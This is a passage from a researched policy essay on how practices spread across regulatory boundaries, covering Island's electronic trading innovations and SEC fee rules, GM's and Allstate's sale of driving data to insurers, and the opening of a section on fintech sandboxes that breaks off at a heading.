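Algorithmic trading uses computer programs to decide when to send, change or cancel orders for shares or other securities. Much of it developed on private trading systems that had fewer duties than stock exchanges, and the large exchanges later bought several of them. The most influential was Island, which a programmer and a trader opened in New York in 1996. *Insurgent capitalism* (MacKenzie and Pardo-Guerra, 2014) traces how features that Island chose freely became, by about 2008, hard for any share-trading venue in North America, Western Europe or East Asia to do without. It draws on Island's source code, interviews with its chief executive and six other employees, and emails from its programmer.

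### Order books and matching engines

An order book is a list of orders that nobody has filled yet, each with a limit on the price. A small one might look like this:

| Orders to buy | Orders to sell |
|---|---|
| 400 shares at $20.01 | 300 shares at $20.02 |
| 700 shares at $20.00 | 500 shares at $20.03 |

A matching engine is the program that compares each new order with the book. Suppose a trader sends an order to buy 600 shares for at most $20.03 each. The engine starts with the cheapest seller, so the trader gets 300 shares at $20.02 and 300 at $20.03, and pays $12,015. An order to buy 600 shares for at most $20.01 each would match no seller and join the book behind the 400 shares already waiting at that price. The spread is the gap between the highest buying price and the lowest selling price, here one cent. Traders who post an order and wait are "makers", and those who accept a posted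 price are "takers".

An electronic communication network, or ECN, is a private system that keeps an order book for its subscribers and matches their orders without a dealer. American officials use a wider term, alternative trading system, which includes ECNs. Electronic order books and matching engines existed before Island opened. Instinet, a network for large institutions, dates from the early 1970s, and exchanges in Toronto, Paris and elsewhere already had electronic order books.

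### Island's traders

In the early 1990s, people who wanted shares listed on Nasdaq mostly had to trade with a dealer, who bought at one price and sold at a higher one. Prices moved in eighths of a dollar. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz showed that dealers in many stocks avoided the odd eighths, which kept the gap between their buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more when it could have been 12.5. On 1,000 shares, a 25-cent gap comes to $250 instead of $125. The dealers eventually paid a reported $910 million to settle claims.

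Island's first users made their living by trading against these dealers. Some dealers had stopped processing small electronic orders during the 1987 crash, so the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pushed Nasdaq to make dealers' quotes binding for such orders. The rule was meant to protect ordinary investors, but professional day traders soon used it to buy from any dealer who was slow to update a price and sell to another at a profit. By the mid-1990s more than 2,000 people were doing this full time, and the dealers called them "SOES bandits", after the Small Order Execution System.

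Josh Levine wrote software for these traders. He and his business partner, Jeffrey Citron, noticed that one user often wanted to sell at the price another wanted to pay, but the dealers would not trade with either of them inside the spread. Island let those users trade with each other. It quoted prices in 256ths of a dollar, so a trader could beat a dealer's price by less than half a cent.

Island was also very fast. Levine ran the matching engine on cheap personal computers and reused the memory record of a recently cancelled order, which was faster than creating a new one. The engine announced each trade without first checking that a disk had stored it. A user in New York got an answer in about two milliseconds, while Instinet could take up to two seconds. These response times come from Levine himself and one other interviewee, but competitors' later efforts to catch up suggest that the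 gap was real. Island's share of Nasdaq trading rose from 4 percent in February 1998 to 9.6 percent four years later.

### Fewer duties than an exchange

Island was legally a broker-dealer, like an ordinary stockbroking firm. It had to obey the securities laws, and after SEC rules of January 1997 its best prices appeared on Nasdaq's public screens. But it did not have the duties of an exchange, which under American law also regulates its own members. According to the Congressional Research Service's 1999 report to Congress, *Alternative Trading Systems*, an exchange had to admit members without discrimination, charge reasonable fees, watch for manipulation and consider the public interest. The SEC's *Regulation of Exchanges and Alternative Trading Systems*, adopted in December 1998, notes that alternative systems also had no obligation to build enough capacity for a surge in trading, and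 that some had failed to cope with one.

Those rules created Regulation ATS, which the SEC put into effect on 21 April 1999. A system could now register as an exchange or remain a broker-dealer with duties that grew with its share of trading:

- Below 5 percent of the volume in every security it traded, it had to notify the SEC that it was operating, file quarterly reports, keep an audit trail and avoid calling itself an exchange.
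- From 5 percent in any nationally traded stock, it also had to feed its best prices in that stock into the public quotation stream through a registered market.
- From 20 percent in any security, it had to admit customers by objective standards and plan for capacity, system integrity and emergencies.

Even the largest systems could remain broker-dealers and leave others to police trades. The SEC kept the power to make a dominant system register as an exchange but saw no need to use it at the time.

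Island announced in 1999 that it would apply to become an exchange, but it was still an ECN in September 2002, when the display requirement began to apply to it in three heavily traded funds. It responded by hiding its order book for those funds from everyone. *Island Goes Dark* (Hendershott and Jones, 2005) found that, in those funds, Island's share of trading fell and trading costs rose. The threshold had given a successful venue a reason to become less open, at least for a while.

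### What the exchanges acquired

Instinet bought Island in 2002, and Nasdaq bought the merged trading system, by then called INET, in 2005. Both times the larger company adopted the smaller one's technology. Island's programmers kept the green screen that Instinet's customers were used to and replaced the engine behind it. Nasdaq had already begun moving towards an electronic order book before the 2005 purchase, but when MacKenzie and Pardo-Guerra wrote their history, a much rewritten version of Levine's code was still running in Nasdaq's matching engines.

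Island's message formats came with the engine. ITCH broadcasts every displayed order and cancellation, so a customer's computer can rebuild the order book. OUCH carries orders and cancellations from customers to the venue. Previously, traders automating their business on Instinet had unplugged the cable from its terminal, decoded characters meant for a screen and sent back simulated keystrokes. Nasdaq still offers ITCH and OUCH to customers who need speed, and many other venues use them or close variants. A former Island programmer also carried the design to Chi-X, writing the matching engine for the venue, which opened in 2007 and took business from Europe's old exchanges.

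Trading firms first put their computers near Island's as a convenience, renting space from a web-hosting company in the same building, 50 Broad Street. Their machines used so much electricity that the landlord could no longer divide the bill by floor area. Around 2002, the trading firm Tradebot realised that messages from its Kansas City office took about ten milliseconds to reach Island, and it paid to put its computers in the building. MacKenzie and Pardo-Guerra know of no earlier paid arrangement of this kind, now called co-location.

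Ten milliseconds mattered to Tradebot because it was an automated market maker, a firm that keeps orders to buy and sell in the book all day and earns the spread. If the price moves before a market maker can cancel, faster traders take its outdated orders and it loses money. Such firms would therefore quote narrow spreads only where they could cancel quickly. Tradebot's founder complained to a rival network, Archipelago, that its system could take a second or two. Archipelago's chief economist, Jamie Selway, remembered then spending a hundred hours on the phone with him, working out how to speed it up. The New York Stock Exchange later bought Archipelago and used its technology to rebuild its own system.

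Several of Island's practices did not carry over. Levine published the order book free on the internet, almost in real time, while exchanges today earn much of their income from selling such data. He resisted complicated order types, which have since multiplied. Island used price steps of 1/256 of a dollar, but American exchanges now quote most shares in whole cents. The exchanges kept the practices that brought in trading volume and dropped those that would have cost them revenue, so they seem to have selected practices rather than passively inherited them.

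### Paying the maker and charging the taker

Levine also invented the rebate. A new venue needs posted orders before anyone has a reason to trade there, so Island paid people to post them. It settled on charging the trader who filled a posted order (the taker) a quarter of a cent per share and paying the trader who had posted it (the maker) a tenth of a cent. The industry calls this maker-taker pricing.

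Suppose 1,000 shares trade at $20.02 on an exchange that charges $0.0030 per share and pays a rebate of $0.0020 per share. The buyer accepts a sell order already in the book and pays $20,020 plus a $3.00 charge. The seller, who posted the order, receives $20,020 plus a $2.00 rebate. The exchange keeps the remaining $1.00. Both traders see a price of $20.02, but after the charge and rebate, the buyer has paid $20.023 per share and the seller has received $20.022.

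| 1,000 shares | Taker pays | Maker receives | Venue keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Island, early 2000s | $2.50 | $1.00 | $1.50 |
| Example above | $3.00 | $2.00 | $1.00 |
| Charge of $0.0010, venue still keeps $1.00 | $1.00 | $0.00 | $1.00 |

A broker often pays the charge or keeps the rebate itself, while its customer pays a fixed commission or none. In the example, the broker is $5.00 better off posting the customer's order than trading at once, even when waiting is worse for the customer. *Reg NMS resized*, by the law firm Davis Polk, lists this conflict of interest among the concerns behind the SEC's recent attempt to lower the charge.

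### The cap on access fees

The SEC first limited the charge in Regulation NMS, a package of market rules. *SEC Issues Regulation NMS Adopting Release*, by the law firm WilmerHale, records that the SEC approved the package by three votes to two on 6 April 2005. One of the rules, Rule 611, generally forbids a venue to execute a trade at a worse price than the best automated quote on another exchange. Since traders would have to deal with whichever exchange showed the best price, that exchange could have charged them whatever it liked. Rule 610 therefore capped the charge at $0.0030 per share for most stocks.

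The SEC based the cap more on what venues already charged than on any calculation of what access should cost. In 2004 it had proposed $0.0010 for an individual market. When it adopted the higher figure, it observed that very few venues charged more than that. The cap was above Island's charge of $0.0025, so it left the business model intact and constrained only the outliers. Like the Gauge Act of 1846, it mostly wrote existing practice into law. Many exchanges went on to charge exactly the maximum.

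By 2023 some in the industry were questioning the cap, which was then 18 years old. IEX (2023), an exchange with a commercial interest in the question, cited exchanges' economies of scale as one reason to doubt it. On 18 September 2024 the SEC cut the cap to $0.0010, the figure it had first proposed twenty years earlier. It also allowed half-cent price steps for some stocks.

The lower cap has not yet taken effect. Exchanges and others sued, and the SEC suspended the change in December 2024 while the case continued. The court rejected the challenge on 14 October 2025. The SEC then gave the industry until November 2026 to comply, and the SEC's *Order Granting Temporary Exemptive Relief* (2026) extended the deadline to the first business day of November 2027 because firms had too many other system changes to make. In the meantime, the exchange MEMX (2026) had asked to keep $0.0030 for stocks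 that still trade in whole cents and to charge up to $0.0015 for those with half-cent steps. The SEC took no position on the request.

The old cap therefore still applies in December 2026, and the new one may never take effect in its present form. On 11 June 2026, the day of the latest postponement, the SEC also proposed to abolish Rule 611, which had made a cap necessary. Gayed (2026), in *The SEC Wants to Drop the Rule Behind 17 Stock Exchanges*, quotes the SEC's trading director, Jamie Selway, formerly of Archipelago, as expecting a decision in the first quarter of 2027, along with recommendations on the fee cap. Gayed writes an investor newsletter and takes the remarks from conference appearances, but the trade press also expects changes early in 2027.

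### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Twice in just over two years, automated trading failed badly enough to prompt official inquiries. In the first failure, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about twenty minutes one afternoon. Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which supervises futures markets, published their findings that September.

Worries about European government debt had already pushed prices down. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-speed firms bought some of the contracts and soon began selling them, largely to one another. That raised the volume, so the program sold faster. In one fourteen-second period these firms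 traded more than 27,000 contracts, while their combined holdings grew by only about 200. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard on the futures exchange paused trading for five seconds, and the price then began to recover.

By then the trouble had spread to individual shares. Many automated traders paused or withdrew, leaving so few orders on the books that some incoming orders traded at "stub quotes", prices such as one cent or nearly $100,000 that dealers posted only to meet a formal duty to quote at all times. The exchanges and the brokers' regulator cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 percent away from those of moments before.

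The crash is weaker evidence against Island's legacy than it may seem. A simple selling program in the futures market set it off, and MacKenzie and Pardo-Guerra point out that this was not the kind of market-making algorithm that traders had perfected on Island. Island's style of trading mattered more in the second phase, when automated market makers could leave the market within moments. The stub quotes were left over from the older, supervised dealer markets. Matching engines executed trades at one cent that a human would have questioned. Regulators banned stub quotes in December 2010 and introduced trading pauses for individual shares that moved too sharply.

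### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, one of the largest American share-trading firms, lost more than $460 million from about 45 minutes of faulty trading. The SEC's October 2013 order against the firm reconstructs what happened.

Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to trading venues. It still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg used a counter to detect when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg, which could no longer stop when an order was complete.

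In late July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail orders. The programmers reused the flag that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician then failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers, and Knight did not require a second person to check. When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers worked properly and the eighth started Power Peg. The router responded to 212 customer orders with more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Staff trying to fix the problem removed the new code from the seven good servers, which then ran Power Peg too. Knight ended up with unwanted holdings of about $3.5 billion and had sold short (sold shares it did not own) another $3.15 billion.

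Knight had warnings and limits, but none could stop an order. Before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg, but nobody treated such messages as alerts. The account that collected the faulty trades had a $2 million limit, but it was not connected to any control that could block trading. The router also did not compare the orders it sent out with those it had received.

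### Trading controls before and after Knight

The SEC's market access rule, 15c3-5, adopted in November 2010, already required effective controls at the time of Knight's failure. Before the rule, some brokers let fast customers send orders to exchanges under the broker's name without going through the broker's checks, because the checks took time. The rule ended this "naked" access and also covered brokers' trading for themselves. Knight paid a $12 million penalty over its failure in the first enforcement case under the rule.

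| Rule | Adopted | Main compliance date | Who must comply | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market access rule (15c3-5) | November 2010 | July 2011 | US brokers with direct access to a trading venue | Block orders that exceed credit or capital limits or appear erroneous; annual certification by the chief executive |
| Regulation SCI | November 2014 | November 2015 | US exchanges, large alternative systems, clearing agencies | Adequate capacity, testing, recovery plans, reports of system failures to the SEC |
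| EU directive MiFID II | May 2014 | January 2018 | Firms that trade by algorithm, and trading venues | Tested algorithms, order limits, a way to cancel all orders at once; fair access to co-location |

Regulation SCI would not have applied to Knight, because it covers the systems of markets, not those of brokers. In 2023 the SEC proposed extending it to the largest brokers, but it withdrew the proposal in June 2025. For large alternative trading systems that trade shares, Regulation SCI replaced the capacity duties in Regulation ATS about sixteen years after Regulation ATS was adopted. Those systems now have much the same technical obligations as an exchange.

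The European rules regulate market design more closely. Venues must be able to halt trading when prices move sharply, must limit how many orders a firm sends for each completed trade, and may not set fees that encourage disorderly trading. In 2012 the European Parliament also voted to make every order stay in the order book for at least half a second. The final law left out this requirement, which would have made Island's style of market making far riskier. Legislators in both places thus accepted machine-speed trading and added controls.

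### Cheaper trading and the race for speed

Trading became cheaper as these practices spread, but there were also many other changes, including the switch from pricing stocks in fractions of a dollar to cents in 2001. In *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?*, Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2011) separated the causes by studying a 2003 change at the New York Stock Exchange. The exchange automated its quotes for some stocks earlier than for others, which made algorithmic trading easier in those stocks first. Spreads narrowed in large stocks after the change, but the effect on small stocks was unclear. The period was also fairly calm, so the study provides little evidence about behaviour in a crisis.

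The best evidence on the crisis itself comes from *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle, Samadi and Tuzun, 2017), an analysis of futures trades on 6 May 2010. It concluded that high-speed firms did not cause the crash and traded much as they had in the days before. This is only partly reassuring, because it means that their normal behaviour did not include absorbing a large sale.

Another complaint is that competition over speed has become wasteful. When the S&P 500 futures price moves, a fund that tracks the same index is briefly mispriced, and whoever reacts first takes the profit. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) found that as firms spent heavily on speed, the median length of such an opportunity fell from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 in 2011, but the profit from each one hardly changed. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina,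 Budish and O'Neill, 2022) used London Stock Exchange records that included failed attempts to trade. It found that races to trade first accounted for about a fifth of trading volume, and estimated that ending them would reduce the cost of trading by 17 percent.

These results are compatible because the studies use different benchmarks. Automated trading can cost investors less than the dealers it replaced but more than a better-designed market would. Budish and his colleagues propose collecting orders over a short interval, perhaps a tenth of a second, and matching them all at one price, so that being a microsecond faster would rarely matter. No large stock exchange has replaced continuous trading with this system, so its benefits remain estimates.

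### Inherited, or simply better?

Share trading was already supervised when Island opened, and Island traded the same shares as Nasdaq. Only its type of venue was lightly regulated. The practices therefore moved between two parts of one regulated sector, which is a smaller change than moving from an online shop to a hospital.

Alternative venues used rebates, paid co-location and the ITCH and OUCH formats before the main exchanges did, but electronic order books existed on regulated exchanges before Island. There is excellent evidence that practices transferred to the main exchanges, including two acquisitions, surviving code, named programmers and formats that kept their names.

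Features that have outlived their purpose are harder to find. ITCH and OUCH still do the job Levine wrote them for. Rebates still have a purpose, though it has changed. They began as a way for a newcomer to draw orders away from entrenched dealers, and exchanges now use them to draw orders away from each other. The best candidate is the $0.0030 cap, which preserves a price level from 2005 that the SEC now considers too high. But MEMX and other exchanges maintain that the money still has a use.

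Feasible alternatives existed, though none had succeeded commercially. In the 1990s, the Arizona Stock Exchange matched orders in periodic auctions, a design that would have removed most of the value of speed, but it failed to attract enough business. Nasdaq could also have continued developing its own system instead of buying INET.

The strongest rival explanation is that share trading would have arrived at something like Island anyway. The economist Lawrence Glosten argued in 1994, before Island existed, that an open electronic order book was the only stable form of market under the conditions he modelled. MacKenzie and Pardo-Guerra reply that dealers still handled most trading in US government bonds when they wrote, even though those bonds are at least as easy to trade as shares. They suggest this was because bonds had no equivalent of Island's rebellion, but also because the government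 relies on those dealers to buy its debt at auction. The comparison therefore does not isolate Island's influence.

Toronto and Paris are better comparisons for the order book, since they adopted one without Island. Co-location would probably have appeared anyway too, because a market that fills earlier orders first gives traders a reason to move their servers closer. But an order book works without rebates, and the electronic exchanges that came before Island did not use them. Of the three practices, maker-taker pricing therefore depended most on where it began.

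## Driving data: from connected-car apps to insurance prices

In car insurance, regulated companies experimented first, unlike in share trading, where the exchanges followed lightly supervised venues. American insurers, which every state supervises, were testing prices based on driving behaviour in the 1990s, before smartphones existed and when few cars could send data. Some insurers later began to buy driving data that carmakers and app developers had gathered, often from people who did not know it could affect their premiums.

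### From a trip to a premium

Telematics combines a vehicle's electronics with satellite positioning and a mobile connection, so data about each trip can reach a company's servers. A built-in system can record speed, distance, time of day, braking, acceleration and whether the driver wears a seat belt. A phone can estimate some of this from its position and motion sensors.

Software turns the readings into events and the events into a score. Suppose an insurer counts a hard brake whenever a car loses more than 8 miles per hour within one second. Slowing from 40 to 31 in a second counts, and slowing from 40 to 34 does not. An invented scoring rule could then be

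score = 100 − 4H − 2S − 0.5N,

where H is the number of hard brakes per 100 miles, S is the number of minutes above 80 miles per hour per 100 miles, and N is the percentage of miles driven between midnight and 4 a.m. Two people each drive 500 miles:

| | Driver A | Driver B |
|---|---|---|
| Hard brakes | 5 (H = 1) | 20 (H = 4) |
| Minutes above 80 mph | 10 (S = 2) | 30 (S = 6) |
| Share of miles at night | 4% | 20% |
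| Score | 100 − 4 − 4 − 2 = 90 | 100 − 16 − 12 − 10 = 62 |

The standard premium is $1,200. The insurer takes off 20 percent for a score of 90 or more, takes off 10 percent for a score of at least 75 but below 90, and adds 15 percent for a score below 65. Driver A pays $960 and driver B pays $1,380. If the insurer offered only discounts, as some programmes do, B would pay $1,200.

Insurers can estimate the real weights from past claims, much as credit scorers estimate theirs from past loans, but the choice of what to count still matters. If B is a nurse whose night miles come from driving home after late shifts, those miles lower B's score by 10 points. Without them, B would score 72 and pay the standard price, so the late shifts add $180 to the premium.

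### Insurers' own programmes

Progressive, a large American car insurer, tried what the industry calls usage-based insurance in Texas in the late 1990s. Its Autograph programme used GPS and a cellular link to charge customers according to how much, when and where they drove. Later programmes used a small device that customers plugged into their cars, typically for about six months. Programmes after that used phone apps.

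Jin and Vasserman's *Buying Data from Consumers* (2021) studies the first major US programme of this type. An unnamed insurer gave them detailed records on more than a million drivers, which they matched with competitors' prices to see what else each customer could have bought. They wanted to know why monitored drivers have fewer accidents. Careful people may be more willing to accept monitoring, or drivers may take more care because an insurer is watching. Monitoring was temporary, which helps separate the two explanations, because caution that depends on being watched should fade once the device is gone.

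Safer drivers were more likely to sign up for monitoring, and those who did became 30 percent safer while monitored. These were volunteers who knew that careful driving could earn them money, so the figure does not show how people would respond if an insurer monitored everyone, or if they did not know about the monitoring.

Many drivers stayed out of the programme even though the insurer offered large discounts. Jin and Vasserman attribute this to strong "demand frictions", meaning reluctance that a lower price does not easily overcome. Dislike of surveillance and the bother of signing up would both count. The programme still lowered the volunteers' premiums and raised the company's profits, according to *Voluntary Self-Monitoring in the Auto Insurance Market* (2021), a summary by the NBER, the research organisation that published the paper. But the insurer had to offer customers discounts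 to get their data. If it bought the same kind of data from a carmaker, it would not have to persuade drivers to sign up.

### General Motors and Smart Driver

General Motors (GM) launched OnStar in 1996 as a built-in system whose features included connecting drivers with emergency services after a crash. *In re Consumer Vehicle Driving Data Tracking Collection* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia, gives one of the fullest accounts of what GM did with drivers' data. The court was deciding whether drivers' lawsuits against GM and two data companies could proceed. At that stage a judge takes the plaintiffs' allegations as true, so the allegations in the ruling are not findings of fact.

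The drivers allege that OnStar approached insurers in 2007 about a central exchange for car data. The attempt failed, and GM arranged mileage discounts with individual insurers instead. From 2015, GM made OnStar standard in all its vehicles. In 2016 it added Smart Driver, which presented safe driving as a kind of game. Smart Driver recorded hard braking and acceleration, driving without a seat belt, speeds above 80 miles per hour and late-night trips. Hetzner (2025) reports in *Caught secretly selling car owners' driving data* that GM collected and sold location and driving data, sometimes as often as every three seconds.

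Many customers apparently never really decided to join. GM required dealers to activate OnStar when they sold a car, rewarded those that complied and penalised those that did not. According to the drivers, some dealers clicked through the agreements themselves. Customers who went through them on their own saw a small box containing the first paragraph of the terms and of the privacy statement. Those who declined got repeated messages warning that they would lose OnStar's services. Customers who had enrolled could leave OnStar only by telephoning GM.

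Even people who read the sign-up text would not have learned about the sales. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) quotes GM as telling Smart Driver customers that it would use the data to give them "insights on your driving behavior". In its privacy notice for Californians, GM denied selling any data about behaviour or location.

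GM was selling the data to LexisNexis Risk Solutions and Verisk, two companies that supply insurers with information about their customers. The drivers say GM first sold data to LexisNexis in 2019, while California says sales to both companies began in 2020. LexisNexis and Verisk calculated driving scores and charged insurers for access. LexisNexis also guaranteed GM a minimum annual payment if GM supplied data from a certain percentage of the vehicles it sold that year, so GM had a financial reason to keep enrolment high. The drivers allege that by 2022 LexisNexis had contracts covering 42 percent of the American car insurance market. GM earned about $20 million in total from the sales, a small sum for a company of its size.

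The *New York Times* reported on 11 March 2024 that the sales had taken place and that some drivers' premiums had gone up as a result. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, later alleged that some people had lost their insurance altogether. Hetzner points out that careful drivers may have paid less. There seems to be no public estimate of how many premiums changed, in which direction or by how much, so the size of the harm is unknown. GM stopped the sales immediately and discontinued Smart Driver in April 2024, according to Schwab's *Feds ban GM from selling data for five years after scandal*.

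### The Federal Trade Commission's order

The FTC proposed a settlement with GM in January 2025 and made it final on 14 January 2026, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. For five years, GM may not disclose location or driving behaviour data to consumer reporting agencies, which compile reports on people for lenders, insurers and employers. The ban applies even if a customer agrees.

The rest of the order lasts for twenty years. The FTC requires GM to get a customer's express consent before collecting, using or sharing data from a connected vehicle, with exceptions such as sending a car's location to emergency services. Customers can ask for a copy of their data, have it deleted and opt out of most collection. They can also turn off precise location tracking if the vehicle has the necessary technology. GM did not have to pay a fine.

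GM must also ask separately for each unrelated service, so it cannot treat one tap on a welcome screen as permission for everything (FTC, 2026). In two of the seven public comments the FTC received, trade associations for insurers and data companies asked it to remove the five-year ban. The insurers' association argued that the ban would harm consumers, limit competition in usage-based insurance and burden smaller insurers. The FTC (2026) replied that GM drivers can still get the discounts by sending their data directly to insurers through phone apps and onboard devices.

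That answers the worry about consumers fairly well, because anyone who wants a discount can still apply for one. It is less convincing about smaller insurers, because a large insurer can afford to develop an app and attract volunteers, while a small one may depend on shared data. The order also binds only GM and its affiliates, although LexisNexis and Verisk sought data from other carmakers.

### Allstate, Arity and phone apps

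Arity, a data company that Allstate founded, makes a software development kit, a package of ready-made code that developers can build into their own products. Customers suing in Illinois allege that Allstate and Arity paid the owners of unrelated consumer apps to include the kit, which sent the two companies information about users' movements. They also allege that the companies used the data for insurance decisions and sold it to other insurers. The Texas attorney general claims that the companies gathered "trillions of miles" of driving data, a phrase quoted by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. White & Case's *Texas Attorney General's Landmark Privacy Lawsuit Signals New Era in Data Privacy Enforcement* reports that the Texas allegations involve 45 million people.

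The apps asked for permission. Fuel Rewards, for example, requested a user's location "to help find the best gas prices near you", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *In re Allstate and Arity Consumer Privacy Litigation*. It added that it would share the location with third parties to offer personalised deals. Life360, which needs location data to work, mentioned sharing for research, advertising and analytics. A user who read and accepted both notices could hardly have guessed that sharing this data might affect an insurance quote.

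The customers also allege that the kit could not reliably tell whether a phone's owner was driving. Suppose driver A in the invented example also travels 100 miles by taxi, 40 of them after midnight, and the taxi drivers brake hard ten times. The phone now shows 600 miles with 15 hard brakes, the same 10 minutes above 80 miles per hour, and 60 night miles. H becomes 2.5, S about 1.7 and N 10, so the score falls from 90 to about 82. The premium rises from $960 to $1,080 because of how other people drove. A device plugged into A's car would not have recorded the taxi trips, though it could still have counted a relative's driving against A if the relative borrowed the car.

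Texas filed its lawsuit in January 2025, the first by any state under a comprehensive privacy law. In April 2025 a trial judge dismissed the claims against Allstate Corporation and Arity 875, the Arity company in the case, because neither had a sufficient connection to Texas, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Allstate Ends Texas Data Collection Claims in Latest Paxton Blow* (2025). Texas appealed the Arity dismissal, and the judges seemed divided at the hearing on 21 May 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Allstate Defense to Paxton App Tracking Suit Splits Texas Court* (2026). No decision has been reported since. The argument so far has been about where Texas may sue, and no court has decided whether the companies did what Texas alleges. In Illinois, a federal judge allowed part of the customers' case to continue in March 2026.

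### What the law already covered

Insurance prices were subject to regulation. State law generally forbids rates that are excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory, which roughly means charging people different prices without a difference in expected cost to justify it. Insurers usually have to file their rating methods with a state official, and in some states they need approval before using them. These filings can also limit what customers can sue over. InsuranceNewsNet's *Allstate can't delete class action over alleged secret app tracking* reports that the judge in the Illinois case threw out state-law claims from places where Allstate had to file its rates, because those claims would have reopened calculations that a regulator had already dealt with.

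The Fair Credit Reporting Act, a federal law from 1970, covers reports that agencies sell to insurers as well as lenders. An agency must follow reasonable procedures to keep its reports accurate, show people their files and investigate errors. An insurer that charges someone more because of a report must tell the person and name the agency. But an insurer generally doesn't need a customer's permission to order a report when deciding whether to offer a policy and at what price. A driver could therefore use these rights only after the data had reached an agency, and might first hear of the report when the premium went up. Claims under the Act against LexisNexis and Verisk are going ahead, according to Bloomberg Law's *GM, Analytics Firms Fail to Shake Lawsuit Over Drivers' Data* (2026).

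Insurance officials reviewed prices, and credit-reporting law governed the reports. Neither system required anyone to check the sign-up screens in dealers' showrooms or fuel apps before companies used them. General consumer law prohibited deception on those screens, and the FTC relied on it, but the agency's order against GM came almost ten years after Smart Driver began.

### Is driving a fairer basis for prices?

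Insurers make a serious case that driving data measures each driver's risk better than the usual alternatives and rewards those least likely to make a claim. Those alternatives include age, sex, marital status, postcode and, in many states, a score based on credit history. A careful driver who lives in an expensive postcode or has fallen behind on a credit card therefore pays more for reasons other than their driving. Consumers' Checkbook's *Should You Let Your Insurer Invade Your Privacy in Exchange for a Discount* puts the savings from monitoring at up to 30 or 40 percent, although some drivers get nothing.

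Jin and Vasserman's results support part of this argument. Monitoring helped the insurer identify safer drivers, and it also made the people it monitored drive more safely, which a price based on age or postcode cannot do. But a braking score may still partly measure postcode, because people who drive on crowded city streets probably have to brake hard more often than people in the country. Night driving may be riskier, but people who work late shifts have little choice about it.

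The improvement in safety also depends on drivers knowing that their driving affects their premium. Smart Driver gave people feedback, and some may have braked more gently because of it. But GM did not tell them that insurers could buy the results, so they had no financial reason to improve. The argument for pricing by behaviour is therefore much stronger when drivers are told that insurers will use their data than when insurers get it without drivers' knowledge.

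A defender of data exchanges could cite another of Jin and Vasserman's results. In their economic model, a rule that let drivers take their monitoring data to competing insurers left consumers worse off, because the insurer that had paid for the data gained less from it and so offered less monitoring. An exchange fed by carmakers avoids this problem, because no single insurer has to pay the full cost of collection. That is a reasonable argument for sharing data, but not for hiding the sharing from drivers. An exchange that clearly asked for permission might meet the same reluctance that limited the insurers' own programmes.

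### What carried over

State-supervised insurers had developed the idea of charging by behaviour, and Progressive's trials preceded Smart Driver by nearly twenty years, so the driving score did not carry over from consumer apps. The way of collecting data and obtaining consent may have, since the insurers' programmes asked drivers for data to set a price, while GM and the apps asked for it to provide something else.

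The evidence for the earlier-use part of this narrower claim is mixed. OnStar used vehicle data for emergency help long before GM sold data to LexisNexis and Verisk. But GM had been looking for insurance customers since 2007, and the drivers in the Georgia case allege that it launched Smart Driver to harvest more data. If so, the Smart Driver game was partly a front for an insurance product from the beginning. The California Attorney General suggests instead that GM's errors may have stemmed from a later decision to make money from data it already had. That account fits carry-over better. The court cases may produce internal documents that settle the question.

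The transfer is easy to trace through contracts, royalties and named databases. It is an example of the channel in which a new product reuses an old product's data source.

Location data was also an unusually clear leftover from the connected-car service. OnStar needed a car's location to send an ambulance or give directions. GM passed location data on to LexisNexis, including where people had parked, which could reveal a visit to a clinic or a church. LexisNexis did not use the locations in its driving scores, even in states where it could have. Verisk's contract prohibited GM from sending precise locations, according to California's complaint, although the drivers in Georgia allege that Verisk received them as well. If California is right, Verisk built the same kind of product without precise locations, so LexisNexis did not need them either.

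Insurers could have used their own opt-in programmes, but these were more expensive than buying data from brokers and reached fewer people. Price and coverage may explain why insurers chose the brokers' data. Cheaper sensors and mobile connections explain much of the spread of telematics, but not the weaker consent, because insurers still asked drivers for consent in the opt-in programmes, which used similar technology.

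The weak consent may have come from insurance itself. Insurers were already buying credit-based scores and claims histories without first asking the people concerned, and driving scores fitted easily into the same kind of report. This precedent probably contributed, so consumer apps are not the only cause. But a claims history comes from a customer's earlier dealings with insurers, while a record of every trip had to come from somewhere else. GM and the app developers obtained it through bundled features and broad privacy terms.

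GM also collected driving data in California through its connected-car services and sold it to both companies. But California prohibits insurers from using driving behaviour to set premiums, and according to the attorney general, insurers ordered no reports on the state's drivers, probably because they had no lawful use for them. The prohibition evidently kept GM's data out of insurance prices, though it also ruled out discounts for careful drivers. It did not stop GM from selling the records of hundreds of thousands of Californians. Bloomberg Law's *General Motors to Pay $12 Million to End Driver Data Probe* (2026) reports that GM agreed in May 2026 to pay $12.75 million over those sales and to stop selling driving data to brokers for five years.

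## Fintech sandboxes: lighter rules granted on purpose

In a regulatory sandbox, a supervisor lets a selected firm try a new product on a limited number of real customers, sometimes under adapted rules, and follows the results from the start. By contrast, General Motors sold its customers' driving data for years before any official acted on how it had obtained their consent. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how financial firms treat their customers, opened the first sandbox in 2016 for fintech (financial technology) firms. Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, counted 73 sandboxes in 57 countries by 2021.

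### An FCA test from application to exit

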